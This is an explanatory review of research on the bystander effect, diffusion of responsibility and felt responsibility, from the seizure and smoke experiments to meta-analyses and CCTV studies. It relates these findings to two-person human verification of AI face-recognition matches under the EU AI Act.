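# Experimental evidence on group size, shared roles and felt responsibility

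## What the experiments vary and what they measure

People who share a task with others often do less of it, check less carefully, or feel less responsible for the result than they would alone. Something similar can happen when a person follows orders. Social psychologists have studied both patterns since the 1960s, at first with staged emergencies and obedience experiments. Economists and neuroscientists have since added their own methods. The findings bear on any job in which several people guard against the same failure, which now includes the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI).

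The EU's AI Act, for example, has a special rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match from such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. (The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.) Suppose that a system at a stadium entrance matches a visitor's face to that of a banned fan, and two members of staff have to approve the match before anyone turns the visitor away. The first may only glance at the photographs before approving the match, expecting the other to catch any mistake. The second may then approve it because the first did, so that neither has examined the match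 carefully.

Human redundancy means giving the same check to two or more people so that one catches what another misses. The two people in the example are overseers, meaning people whose job is to watch, approve, correct or stop an AI system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as monitoring plus intervention, and note that organisations often divide it among several people. For example, an operator may watch single outputs while an expert reviews borderline cases and developers follow the system's behaviour over time. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer more narrowly, as someone who is prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene. This definition excludes a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging it, and would also exclude the two careless reviewers at the stadium, despite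 their title.

### What experimenters vary

The experiments vary one or more of three things: how many people could act, how they divide the task or decision, and whether someone else gives the order.

The first experiments varied the number of people. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students overhear what sounded like a seizure and varied how many others each student believed could also hear it. Work of this kind established the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to help when other potential helpers are present. Darley and Latané suggested that the duty to help and the blame for not helping spread over everyone present, and that a person who cannot see the others may assume one of them has already acted. Diffusion of responsibility, in the strict sense, covers only the spreading of the duty, where a person feels less responsible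 because several people share the task or the decision. Felt responsibility is how responsible a person says they feel for an outcome, as distinct from what they do and how others blame them.

Whether people can see one another also matters. Someone behind a closed door knows only that others are there, while someone in the same room can watch their faces. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which each person reads the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* describes the result as "group behavioral paralysis". People in such a group fail to act because they don't think there is an emergency, not necessarily because they feel less responsible.

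The way a task is divided affects how much each person's contribution matters. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* models diffusion as a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person bears the cost of contributing, and no one benefits otherwise. In tasks that pool everyone's work, such as a tug-of-war, researchers look for social loafing, which is a reduction in individual effort when results are pooled. In a vote, the importance of a member's choice depends on whether the member is pivotal, meaning that the choice decides the outcome, given what the others do. At the stadium entrance, a single refusal blocks the match, so a reviewer is pivotal if the other reviewer is going to approve but not if the other is going to refuse, even though two people share the decision in both cases.

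Group size and causal role can lead to different predictions about how responsible each member is. In the experiments in *Finding fault*, members of a losing team had unequal causal roles, and observers assigned blame. If responsibility simply shrinks as more people share it, those roles should make no difference.

Obedience experiments add an authority figure. Displacement of responsibility is a drop in felt responsibility that occurs because the person sees someone in authority as responsible for the act. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) lists both displacement and diffusion as forms of what Bandura calls moral disengagement, the ways people switch off self-blame for harmful conduct. Other forms include euphemism, comparison with worse acts, and contempt for the victim. Displacement and diffusion are hard to tell apart outside the laboratory. A junior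 reviewer who approves whatever a senior colleague has approved may be sharing the decision or deferring to rank, and only an experiment that varies the number of people and the presence of authority separately can show which.

### What they measure, and why the measures can part

Researchers measure four kinds of result, including conduct and felt responsibility. Conduct is the simplest and covers whether a person helps, how fast, how hard they work and how many faults they find. Felt responsibility is measured by asking people to rate it. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), people who could give another participant mild electric shocks rated how responsible they had felt for the outcomes, using a sliding scale from not responsible at all to fully responsible.

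Indirect measures are meant to capture the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own action and, through it, events in the world. The most important one in this literature is temporal binding, the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its result. *The impact of facial expression and communicative gaze of a humanoid robot* explains that such a measure is useful because participants are not asked about agency, so it depends less than a rating does on what people believe about themselves. The fourth result is the outcome for the group, meaning whether anyone helps the victim or whether the wrong match gets through.

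Felt responsibility and behavior do not necessarily change together. A person may feel less responsible and act no differently, because other reasons to act may be enough. A reviewer who feels only half responsible for a wrong match may still compare the photographs carefully, out of habit or because a supervisor audits the log. Bandura made a related distinction between duty to one's superiors and accountability for the effects of one's actions. He was describing functionaries who work conscientiously at something terrible and feel no responsibility for the harm, but the same split can occur in harmless jobs. Where it does, a rating of felt responsibility is a poor guide to how well someone checks.

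Behaviour can also change without a change in self-report. Darley and Latané's participants reported the seizure less often when they believed that more people were listening, yet they said that the others had not affected their behaviour. According to the article's abstract, the presence of bystanders reduced feelings of personal responsibility, but Darley and Latané published no rating of those feelings and inferred the drop from participants' behaviour.

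Ratings and indirect measures can also give different results. When Caspar and colleagues tested people in a brain scanner, ratings of responsibility fell by more than half under orders, while temporal binding did not change on average. This may partly depend on which question people are answering. Causing something, controlling it and being responsible for it are different. For example, a person wobbling on an unfamiliar bicycle knows who is causing the movement but feels little control over it. According to *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, researchers still disagree about whether explicit and implicit measures capture the same experience.

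### Individual rate and group rate

The outcome for a group can even move in the opposite direction from the conduct of its members, for reasons of plain arithmetic. The individual rate is the chance that a given person acts. The group rate is the chance that at least one person in the group acts. Suppose that each of n people acts with probability p, and that their choices are independent, so that knowing what one person did gives no clue to what another did. Each fails to act with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail together with probability (1 − p)^n. Hence:

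group rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Darley and Latané gave this formula in a footnote. Each of their groups consisted of one real participant and taped voices, so they could observe individual rates but needed the formula to calculate what a real group would have done.

Invented figures for the stadium show how the two rates can diverge. A reviewer working alone catches 80% of wrong matches. When a second reviewer joins, each relaxes and catches only 60%. But a wrong match now gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so the pair catches 84%. The pair would do worse than the lone reviewer only if each member caught less than about 55% (one minus the square root of 0.2).

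So a bystander effect does not by itself mean that a victim is worse off in a crowd. In *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, Stalder (2008) complained that the literature often blurs this distinction and that some textbooks define the bystander effect by the victim's chance of getting help. He reanalysed studies in which bystanders knew of each other but could not see or talk to each other. As groups grew, the individual rate fell and the calculated group rate rose.

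This calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss cases independently, but reviewers who see the same blurred photograph and the same confident score may well miss the same cases. If each reviewer catches a case with probability p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss it is (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 60%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint misses from 16% to 28%, so the pair catches 72%, fewer than one person working alone. A correlation of only about 0.17 is enough to cancel the gain from adding a second reviewer. If the two always miss the same cases, the pair catches only 60%. Reviewers with different blind spots, however, will miss fewer cases together than if their misses were independent.

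People who can see each other also react to each other. One person's calm may keep the others from acting, and one person's help may prompt others to join in or make their help unnecessary. In such studies, Stalder found that the group rate neither rose nor fell with group size. Counting the helpers is misleading here, since someone who stays put after another person has stepped in has not failed in the same way as someone who stays put when nobody has. Latané and Nida, whose 1981 review Stalder was reworking, instead used the formula to calculate the individual rate from the observed group rate. This is reasonable, but it assumes that people act independently, which is least plausible when they can see each other.

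### Effect sizes, intervals and replications

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert results into an effect size to compare them. For a difference between two groups, they commonly use d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If people working alone rate their responsibility at 70 out of 100 on average, people in groups rate theirs at 60, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.5. If the scores are bell-shaped, the average person working alone would give a higher rating than about 69% of the people in groups. The statistic g is d with a correction for small samples. Studies often report the link between two quantities as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1.

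A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in an estimate as a range. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. If the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. A wide interval may also be compatible with a large effect, so a study that does not detect an effect has not necessarily ruled one out.

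A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible with new participants. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method, which may show that a finding holds more widely but can also end up testing something other than the original claim. In *Bystander Effect*, Barleben and O'Mahony count one experiment with Manchester United supporters as a conceptual replication of Darley and Latané. The supporters came across a fallen jogger and helped more often when he wore their club's shirt. Because the experiment varied the shirt and not the number of onlookers, it provides some evidence about who gets help but very little about whether group size matters.

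Replications tend to find smaller effects than the original studies. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 claims from 164 papers. About 49% of the papers held up, with a confidence interval from 44% to 55%, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The papers dated from 2009 to 2018, so the figure does not apply directly to the classic experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, but two of the likely causes apply to studies from any period.

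Small samples give erratic estimates, some much too high and some much too low. Journals favour statistically significant results, which would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. In a small sample only a large estimate can be significant, so the overestimates get published and the underestimates don't. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* demonstrates this with data on brain damage and the deficits that follow. The researchers drew many random samples of different sizes from the same data. About 37% of the samples of 30 gave a significant result, and in those the damage appeared to explain an average of 26% of the variation in the deficit. In samples of 360 the average was 11%.

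Larger samples make results more reliable, and so does preregistration, in which researchers file their hypothesis, sample size and analysis plan before they see the data, so they cannot pick the analysis that happened to work. Earlier experiments on ego depletion, the popular theory that self-control draws on a reserve that runs down with use, averaged 27 people per condition. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* reports a larger, preregistered test that did not find the effect. Darley and Latané compared 13 people who thought they alone had heard the seizure with 13 who thought four others had heard it too. The difference between the groups was large, but its true size remains uncertain because the samples were so small.

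## Staged emergencies in the laboratory

### The murder of Kitty Genovese

In the early hours of March 13, 1964, Winston Moseley stabbed and killed Kitty Genovese near her apartment in Queens, New York. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* claimed on its front page that 38 people had watched him attack her three times over more than half an hour, and that nobody had called the police until she was dead. Commentators blamed moral decay or the coldness of city life. Darley and Latané thought the number of witnesses might be part of the problem. The neighbours could see lights and figures in one another's windows, so each knew that others were watching but could not tell whether anyone had called for help.

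Much of the newspaper story was wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, checked it against the trial transcripts and other legal documents and found no evidence that 38 people saw the attack. Five neighbours testified at the trial. Three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none reported seeing the stabbing. One shouted at Moseley, who ran off, and Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily around the corner of the building. Moseley attacked her again in a stairwell at the back, out of sight of the neighbours who testified. She was still alive when the police arrived.

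Some neighbours may still have failed Kitty Genovese. Charles Skoller, the assistant district attorney at the time, later said that many people heard the screams, possibly more than 38. He also said that prosecutors kept two witnesses off the stand because their conduct was so bad it might distract the jury. Residents have claimed that someone called the police after the first attack, but these are recollections from decades later, and Manning and colleagues do not treat them as conclusive.

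Manning and colleagues found the story of the murder in all ten popular textbooks they examined. The story is a poor illustration of the bystander effect, but they stress that its flaws do not undermine the experiments it prompted. Those experiments compared people who met the same emergency alone or with others, a comparison that even an accurate account of one murder cannot provide.

### The seizure experiment

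Darley and Latané recruited 72 psychology students at New York University, 59 women and 13 men, supposedly to discuss the personal problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. The experimenter said that the separate rooms would spare everyone embarrassment and that he would not listen to the discussion. In fact, the rooms let Darley and Latané play recordings in place of the other students, and the experimenter's absence meant nobody was obviously in charge. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a participant could not talk to the other listeners during the emergency or find out what they were doing.

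One of the recorded students mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. When his second turn came, he began calmly but soon started to stammer, choke and ask for help. It was clear after about 70 seconds that something was badly wrong, and the recording cut out after 125 seconds. To report the seizure, a participant only had to leave the room and speak to an assistant at the end of the corridor. The experimenter ended the session if the participant had not come out within six minutes.

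The main comparison covers 52 women. The men and five other women took part only in variations on the three-person group. Darley and Latané excluded two people who had not believed the seizure was real. The last column of the table is calculated from the reporting rates using the group-rate formula.

| Other listeners, as the participant believed | Participants | Reported before the recording cut out | Average time to report | Calculated chance that at least one bystander reports by then |
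|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The individual rate fell steeply, but the calculated group rate hardly changed. It is about 86% for two bystanders (1 − 0.38²) and about 84% for five (1 − 0.69⁵). The victim would therefore have had much the same chance of getting help before his voice cut out if the bystanders acted independently, which is a reasonable assumption for people in separate rooms who cannot communicate.

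The percentages in the table exclude people who reported the seizure only after the recording had cut out. Eventually, everyone who believed they were the only listener reported it, as did 62% of those who believed that four others were listening. Half of the people who reported it in the largest groups did so after the recording had cut out. If each of five bystanders independently has a 62% chance of eventually acting, the chance that at least one will do so is about 99%.

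The larger group mainly delayed help. Darley and Latané calculated that by 45 seconds into the seizure, the victim would have had about a 50% chance of getting help with a single bystander and no chance with five. After the first minute, the chance of getting help was high for every group size. Such a delay might not matter much when someone has a seizure, but it would if someone had stopped breathing.

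The formula magnifies the uncertainty from such small samples. The 31% is 4 people out of 13, and a 95% confidence interval around it runs from about 13% to 58%, so the group rate for five bystanders could be anywhere from about 49% to 99%. The experiment is good evidence that individuals were slower to act when they thought four others were listening, but much weaker evidence that the victim's chances of getting help stayed the same. Even for individuals, the difference in speed between having no other listener and having one was not statistically significant.

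It is also unclear how many participants took the seizure seriously. Darley and Latané judged that almost everyone thought it was real, based on the participants' nervousness and what they muttered into microphones they believed were off. But 20 of 65 participants later ticked "I thought it must be some sort of fake" on a list of thoughts that might have crossed their minds. They filled in the list after learning about the deception, which may have affected their memories. The answers did not differ significantly between group sizes, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the effect, although it may have lowered the reporting rate overall.

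The participants who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these people had never decided against helping and were still torn over what to do. They also tested whether personality or background predicted who would report quickly. Of 16 such measures, only the size of the community where a participant grew up had a statistically significant correlation with speed (r = −0.26). With 16 tests, chance alone would produce about one such result.

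### Smoke and a fall

In a second experiment, published the same year, Latané and Darley put bystanders in the same room. Male students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to come through a wall vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When a student sat with two confederates (people working for the experimenters) who noticed the smoke and carried on writing, only 10% did. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants. Someone reported the smoke in only three of these groups, even though it had filled the room by the end, according to an online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

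Here the group rate fell as well. A group of three who could see one another was less likely to produce a report of the smoke than one person alone. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting it and acted independently, at least one would do so about 98% of the time. In the experiment, someone reported it in 38% of the groups. There were only eight groups, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval is about 69%.

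Latané and Rodin got a similar result in 1969 with an accident to somebody else. A woman running what looked like a market research survey left male students to fill in a form and went into the next room. A recording then played the sound of a crash and the woman crying out that she had hurt her foot. Of the students who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a confederate who ignored the noise. At least one person helped in 40% of pairs of strangers and in 70% of pairs of friends. Both rates were below the 91% expected if two people had acted independently at the lone rate.

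### Three explanations and how to separate them

Diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance could each explain why people hold back in front of others. So could evaluation apprehension, the fear of being judged. Someone may be fairly sure that a stranger needs help and feel responsible for giving it, but stay put because a false alarm would be embarrassing. The three explanations suggest different remedies. For example, naming one person as responsible should reduce diffusion of responsibility, but it would do little for a group whose members have all concluded that nothing is wrong.

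The seizure experiment comes closest to isolating diffusion of responsibility. Participants couldn't see or hear the other listeners during the emergency, so nobody else's calm could mislead them, and the other listeners couldn't watch them make a mistake. Participants may still have worried about looking foolish to the experimenter, but that worry applied whether or not they believed others were listening.

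Even so, the design cannot separate diffusion of responsibility from the assumption that another listener has already gone for help. Someone who assumes this can feel just as responsible but see nothing left to do.

Other researchers tried to test diffusion without changing the size of the group. Korte, in *Group Influences on the Helpfulness of Accident Witnesses*, varied whether the participant was the only bystander able to help, and predicted that people would help more often if the others were incapacitated. Bickman (1969), in *The Effect of the Presence of Others on Bystander Intervention*, compared a fellow bystander who could help with one who couldn't. Because the number of people stayed the same, the mere presence of others cannot explain a difference between the conditions. But a bystander who is unable to help cannot have gone for help already, so the conditions differ both in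 how responsible participants feel and in whether they can assume someone else has acted. Separating these two effects would require telling participants that nobody has acted yet, while leaving the others free to act.

The smoke experiment is better evidence for pluralistic ignorance. The experimenters controlled the confederates' calm, and it had a large effect. Students who did not report the smoke tended to explain it afterwards as steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and did not say that they had left a fire for somebody else to deal with. They were also in the room, so anyone who believed there was a fire had a selfish reason to act. Still, the confederates could see the student, so some students may have kept quiet to avoid looking nervous.

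Latané and Rodin's comparison between friends and strangers helps to rule out an explanation based on numbers alone. If responsibility were simply divided by the number of people present, it should have shrunk equally in both kinds of pair. The friends may have been better at reading each other's reactions, less afraid of embarrassment in front of each other, or more inclined to feel responsible together. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

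To isolate the fear of being judged, an experimenter has to let others watch the participant without letting the participant watch them. Latané and Darley did this in an experiment published in 1976, using cameras and monitors to control who could see whom. People helped least when they could both see the other bystander and be seen. The explanations are therefore compatible, and all of them may operate at once in an ordinary room.

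### Replications

Schwartz and Clausen (1970), in *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency*, repeated the seizure experiment with 179 undergraduates and added several conditions. Women were significantly slower to help when other bystanders were present, but men were not. This is compatible with the original result, because Darley and Latané made their main comparison among women and tested men in only one group size. However, the experiment does not support a general claim about both sexes.

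The two experiments also differ on whether another bystander's medical training matters. In one of Darley and Latané's variations, the other listener said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. All five participants who heard this reported the seizure before the recording cut out, and they were no slower than the rest. In Schwartz and Clausen's larger experiment, a medically competent bystander slowed women down further and made them less likely to help the victim directly and more likely to report the emergency. This may be sensible, since an untrained person can reasonably leave first aid to someone with training. A slower response in company does not always mean that a person cares less or has shirked a duty.

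Schwartz and Clausen also measured how readily participants accept reasons for denying responsibility, which they treated as a personality trait. Both the presence of others and the presence of a competent bystander had particularly strong effects on women who accept such reasons easily. This pattern would have no obvious explanation if responsibility had nothing to do with the bystander effect. But the researchers could not assign the trait at random, so something correlated with it may have caused the pattern instead. A general attitude towards responsibility is also different from how responsible someone feels during a particular emergency.

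There are fewer recorded replications of the experiment than its fame would suggest. Barleben and O'Mahony discuss a 1981 review and several conceptual replications, but no direct or preregistered replication of the 1968 procedure. Their overview is incomplete, however, as it omits Schwartz and Clausen. Ethics committees would now closely scrutinise an experiment that makes students believe somebody may be dying, and many psychology students would recognise the original. Most of the support for the bystander effect has come from experiments with other emergencies, which Fischer and colleagues pooled in a 2011 meta-analysis.

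Some of those experiments suggest that company does not always discourage people from helping. Levine and Crowther (2008) showed people security camera footage of a man attacking a woman and varied who was watching with them. According to Barleben and O'Mahony, women said they would be more likely to intervene when they were with other women and less likely when they were with men. Men were most willing when they were the only man among women. These results suggest that diffusion depends on more than the number of bystanders.

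### Asking people how responsible they feel

None of the classic emergency experiments described here measured felt responsibility directly. Researchers have done so more recently with vignettes (short written scenarios). In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, Nardi-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Prada and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,550 people in Spain to imagine witnessing a man's violence against his partner and, separately, a robbery. The survey software randomly assigned them to be either the only witness or one of several. They rated their responsibility to intervene from 1 to 7, along with the severity of the situation and the likelihood that they would respond in various ways.

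In the scenario about partner violence, responsibility ratings averaged 5.45 for sole witnesses and 5.14 for people who imagined others being present. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about 0.2 standard deviations (d). The reported η² (eta squared) was .009, meaning that the number of witnesses accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The drop is consistent with diffusion of responsibility, but people who imagined other witnesses also rated the violence as slightly less severe (6.34 instead of 6.53), and this effect was about as large. They may have felt less responsible partly because the situation seemed less serious, and not only because they shared the duty with others.

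Intentions changed even less. The average likelihood of calling the police was 6.01 for sole witnesses and 5.91 when other witnesses were present, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .169). Of the responses compared, only doing nothing because "it's not my business" differed significantly. It was slightly more likely with other witnesses present, but rare in both versions.

Felt responsibility may still matter to helping despite this result. In a further survey of 755 people, Nardi-Rodríguez and colleagues found that it was a key predictor of the intention to help. But a small drop in responsibility should produce an even smaller drop in intentions. If the correlation between the two were 0.4 and entirely causal, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations in responsibility would lower intentions by 0.08 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the police question. This is roughly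 the difference the researchers observed, and it is too small to detect reliably even with 1,550 people.

Vázquez-González, Nardi-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, reported a slightly different pattern for a woman harassed in public. Sole witnesses said they were more likely to call the police and to help the victim than witnesses who were not alone. Both effects were small, and the other six responses showed no reliable difference. The researchers did not compare felt responsibility between sole and multiple witnesses, so the study cannot show whether it was also lower when others were present. The study also does not appear to be independent of the 2024 article. Both report the same number of participants, average age and split between men and women, which suggests that the same people answered both sets of questions.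 The participants were volunteers recruited mainly through social media, and 79% were women.

Stated intentions are a weak guide to what people do in an emergency. Someone who reads a vignette knows that an attack is taking place, has time to think and faces no danger. The reader also can't misread other bystanders' calm or feel embarrassed in front of them, so two of the three processes used to explain the bystander effect have little chance to operate. People may also misjudge how much others influence them. Darley and Latané's participants denied being influenced just after the experiment, and people who are only imagining an emergency are unlikely to judge this better.

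People also have an incentive to give flattering answers. The Spanish researchers adjusted for this general tendency, but their questionnaire for measuring it was not very reliable. They note that up to 90% of the Spanish public say they would help a victim of partner violence. Yet in 2022, none of the 102,391 calls to the main Spanish hotline for victims came from a stranger, and only 2.3% came from other people outside the victim's family or inner circle. Strangers may have called the police instead, so these figures do not measure how often people fail to help. Still, they give little reason to take the 90% at face value.

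Stated intentions sometimes match behavior. Barleben and O'Mahony report that Levine and Crowther found the same pattern when they later observed actual helping. But a vignette study cannot establish such a match by itself. The Spanish surveys provide evidence that imagining other witnesses slightly lowers felt responsibility, but they cannot show how large the drop would be with a real victim in the next room, or whether it would keep anyone from helping.

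## Pooled results and camera footage of real incidents

### The size of the average effect

A single staged emergency has one kind of victim, one setting and often only a few dozen participants. Reviews that pool many experiments give a better idea of whether people generally help less when others are present, and by how much. Bibb Latané and Steve Nida published the first large review in 1981. People helped more often when alone in 48 of its 56 comparisons, according to Barleben and O'Mahony. Overall, around 75% of people helped when alone and less than 53% in groups.

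Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) brought the evidence up to 2010 in *The Bystander-Effect*, a meta-analysis that averaged 105 independent effect sizes from over 7,700 participants, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The overall effect was g = −0.35, where the minus sign means that people helped less when others were present.

To translate g into helping rates, suppose that people's inclination to help follows a bell curve, that they help when it exceeds a fixed threshold, and that the presence of others lowers it by 0.35 standard deviations. If 75% of people would help when alone, about 63% would help with others present. If 50% would help when alone, about 36% would help with others present. If two bystanders each have a 63% chance of helping and act independently, the victim would still have an 86% chance of getting help, compared with 75% from a lone bystander.

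On the same conversion, the rates in the 1981 review give an effect of at least 0.6, and the gap between the smallest and largest groups in the seizure experiment gives about 1.5. The seizure experiment is the most famous demonstration of the bystander effect, but its effect was much larger than is typical. Part of the difference may be due to its larger group of imagined listeners.

### Danger

Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when the emergency was dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when helping risked physical harm. These features tend to occur together, as they do in most fights, so comparing studies can't easily show which one matters.

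An earlier experiment varied the danger and kept the rest of the situation the same. In *The unresponsive bystander*, Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) expected the bystander effect to disappear in a dangerous emergency, because people would recognise it faster and find it harder to justify not helping. *The bystander phenomenon revisited* (Jarrett, 2005) describes the procedure. The 86 participants thought they were watching a live video of strangers flirting in the next room. In the third clip, an actor became abusive and then violent towards a woman. He was very large for some participants and skinny for others. Half the participants watched alone, and half sat with a confederate who shrugged and said they didn't want to get involved.

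When the man was skinny, 50% of those watching alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with the confederate did. When he was large, the rates were 44% and 40%. Danger made almost no difference to people who were alone, but it seems to have cancelled the confederate's influence. This may be because people who see someone else shrug can believe that a quarrel is harmless, but not that an obviously dangerous attack is. If so, danger mainly reduces pluralistic ignorance, and people may still feel less responsible when somebody else is there.

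However, each condition had only about 21 people, so the gap of four percentage points between 44% and 40% is very uncertain, and the true difference could be around 30 points in either direction. The experiment is reasonable evidence that danger weakens the bystander effect, but it does not establish that the effect disappears. *The Positive Bystander Effect* (Fischer and Greitemeyer, 2013) later made the stronger claim that passive bystanders increase helping when the helper expects serious negative consequences.

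### Passive confederates and real bystanders

The 2011 meta-analysis also found a weaker effect when the bystanders were not strangers, were all men, or were real participants who did not know about the experiment. It was stronger when the others were confederates told to stay passive, or were present only virtually, like the recorded listeners in the seizure experiment.

The passive confederates in the classic studies never did what a real bystander might do, such as look alarmed, ask what was going on or get up to check. Latané and Rodin's experiment with the injured woman allows a rough comparison between confederates and real strangers. If the two strangers in each pair acted independently, about 23% of individuals helped, compared with 7% of students sitting with a confederate and 70% of students alone. In the smoke experiment, the same calculation suggests that about 15% of individuals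 in groups of three real participants reported the smoke, compared with 10% of students sitting with confederates and 75% of students alone.

Confederates therefore seem to have exaggerated the effect in these experiments without creating it. Experiments with confederates estimate how people behave when no one around them will act, but real crowds often include someone who will.

### Model choice and missing studies

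The figure of −0.35 comes from a fixed-effects model, which assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. If so, 7,700 participants would be enough to estimate the effect to within about 0.05 in either direction. But the assumption is hard to accept, because Fischer and colleagues themselves found that the effect depends on the danger and on who the bystanders are.

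A random-effects model suits evidence like this better. It allows the true effect to differ between situations (heterogeneity) and estimates both the average and the spread. The spread can matter more than the average. For example, if true effects averaged −0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the presence of other people would increase helping in about one situation in eight. Research on sexual violence has produced mixed results of this kind. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention* covers 17 studies that considered the presence of other bystanders, and reports that it inhibited intervention in some and encouraged it in others.

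Publication bias could also have inflated the average. The meta-analysis has about 73 participants per effect size, or about 37 per condition in a simple comparison of two groups. A study of that size needs an observed effect of about 0.46 to reach statistical significance. If the true effect were 0.35, only about a third of such studies would reach significance, and those would overestimate the effect. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* reports a field experiment in bars that narrowly missed significance. It gave 120 people a chance to help pick up some mouthpieces, and 73.8% of those who were alone helped, compared with 57.6% of those with others present. This effect is slightly larger than the meta-analysis average, but the p-value was 0.06.

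Publication bias is less likely to account for the whole bystander effect. If the presence of others made no difference, about as many comparisons should show more helping in groups as show more helping by people alone. Latané and Nida found 48 comparisons in which people alone helped more and at most 8 in which groups did, so around 40 contrary results would have to be missing. The true average effect could well be smaller than 0.35, but it probably isn't zero.

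### The victim's chances in the experiments

Latané and Nida also asked whether a victim is more likely to get help from a group or from one person. For bystanders who knew about each other but could not communicate, they reported average rates of 89% for groups and 84% for people alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stalder found an arithmetic error. Latané and Nida had apparently added the rates from 24 studies and divided by 23. The correct average for people alone was 82%, which made the advantage of groups statistically significant.

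The table gives the average chance that at least one person helped, which Stalder calculated from the data in the 1981 review. The number of results in each average is in brackets. The table leaves out five results for other group sizes.

| Bystanders | Separated, other bystanders not real | Able to see or talk to each other, other bystanders not real | Able to see or talk to each other, all real |
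|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% (13) | 80% (17) | 61% (32) |
| 2 | 87% (10) | 68% (22) | 51% (24) |
| 3 | 91% (4) | 63% (6) | 49% (4) |
| 4 | 84% (3) | 86% (3) | – |
| 5 | 93% (5) | 99% (1) | 58% (4) |

The group figures in the first two columns of percentages are calculated from individual rates, and only the last column shows what real groups did. The calculation is reasonable for separated bystanders but much less so for people who sat with confederates, because they were reacting to a passive group, and a real group would stop being passive as soon as one member helped.

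Stalder's finding that group size made no difference when bystanders could communicate conflicts with Latané and Nida's 1981 review, which compared each group with people who faced the same emergency alone and concluded that groups who could communicate were less likely to help. Stalder objected that this comparison treats a pair the same as a group of five. But his correlation mixes results from emergencies that differ greatly in how willing they make people to help, and most of the real groups were pairs. Latané and Nida's matched comparison is probably the better guide to whether a victim should prefer one onlooker to two or three. Its result is fragile, though, because their tables also give averages weighted by sample size, and in those, groups did at least as well as people alone.

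The results for separated bystanders are clearer and bear more directly on diffusion of responsibility. Latané and Nida thought that only diffusion could make people who can't see each other less likely to help. If they were right, diffusion reduces each person's willingness to help, but not by enough to cancel the advantage of having more potential helpers. Stalder found the same pattern in three studies of requests for help sent by e-mail or over the internet. As the number of recipients rose, each was less likely to respond, but the sender was more likely to get help. Two of these studies used real groups, so the result does not depend on a formula.

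### Street conflicts on camera

Hardly any of these experiments involved real violence, and few had more than a handful of bystanders, but security cameras record both real violence and larger groups. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied footage from the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Camera operators had instructions to record every public conflict they noticed, from animated disagreements to serious violence, so the sample was not limited to cases that reached the police. From 1,225 clips, the researchers kept 219 that showed a conflict between at least two people, were clear enough to analyse, had few or no breaks and began before any police or paramedics arrived.

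Four trained assistants counted the bystanders, meaning everyone present except the two people in the initial conflict. They recorded an intervention when a bystander tried to calm the situation, for example by gesturing, standing between the opponents, pulling an aggressor away or comforting the victim. A second coding of 24 clips showed good agreement between assistants.

At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and an average of 3.76 bystanders intervened. The researchers found no significant difference between the three countries. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.10, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.18. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of an intervention is 91% with 16 bystanders, about the average number present, this ratio implies about 79% with 6 bystanders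 and 96% with 26.

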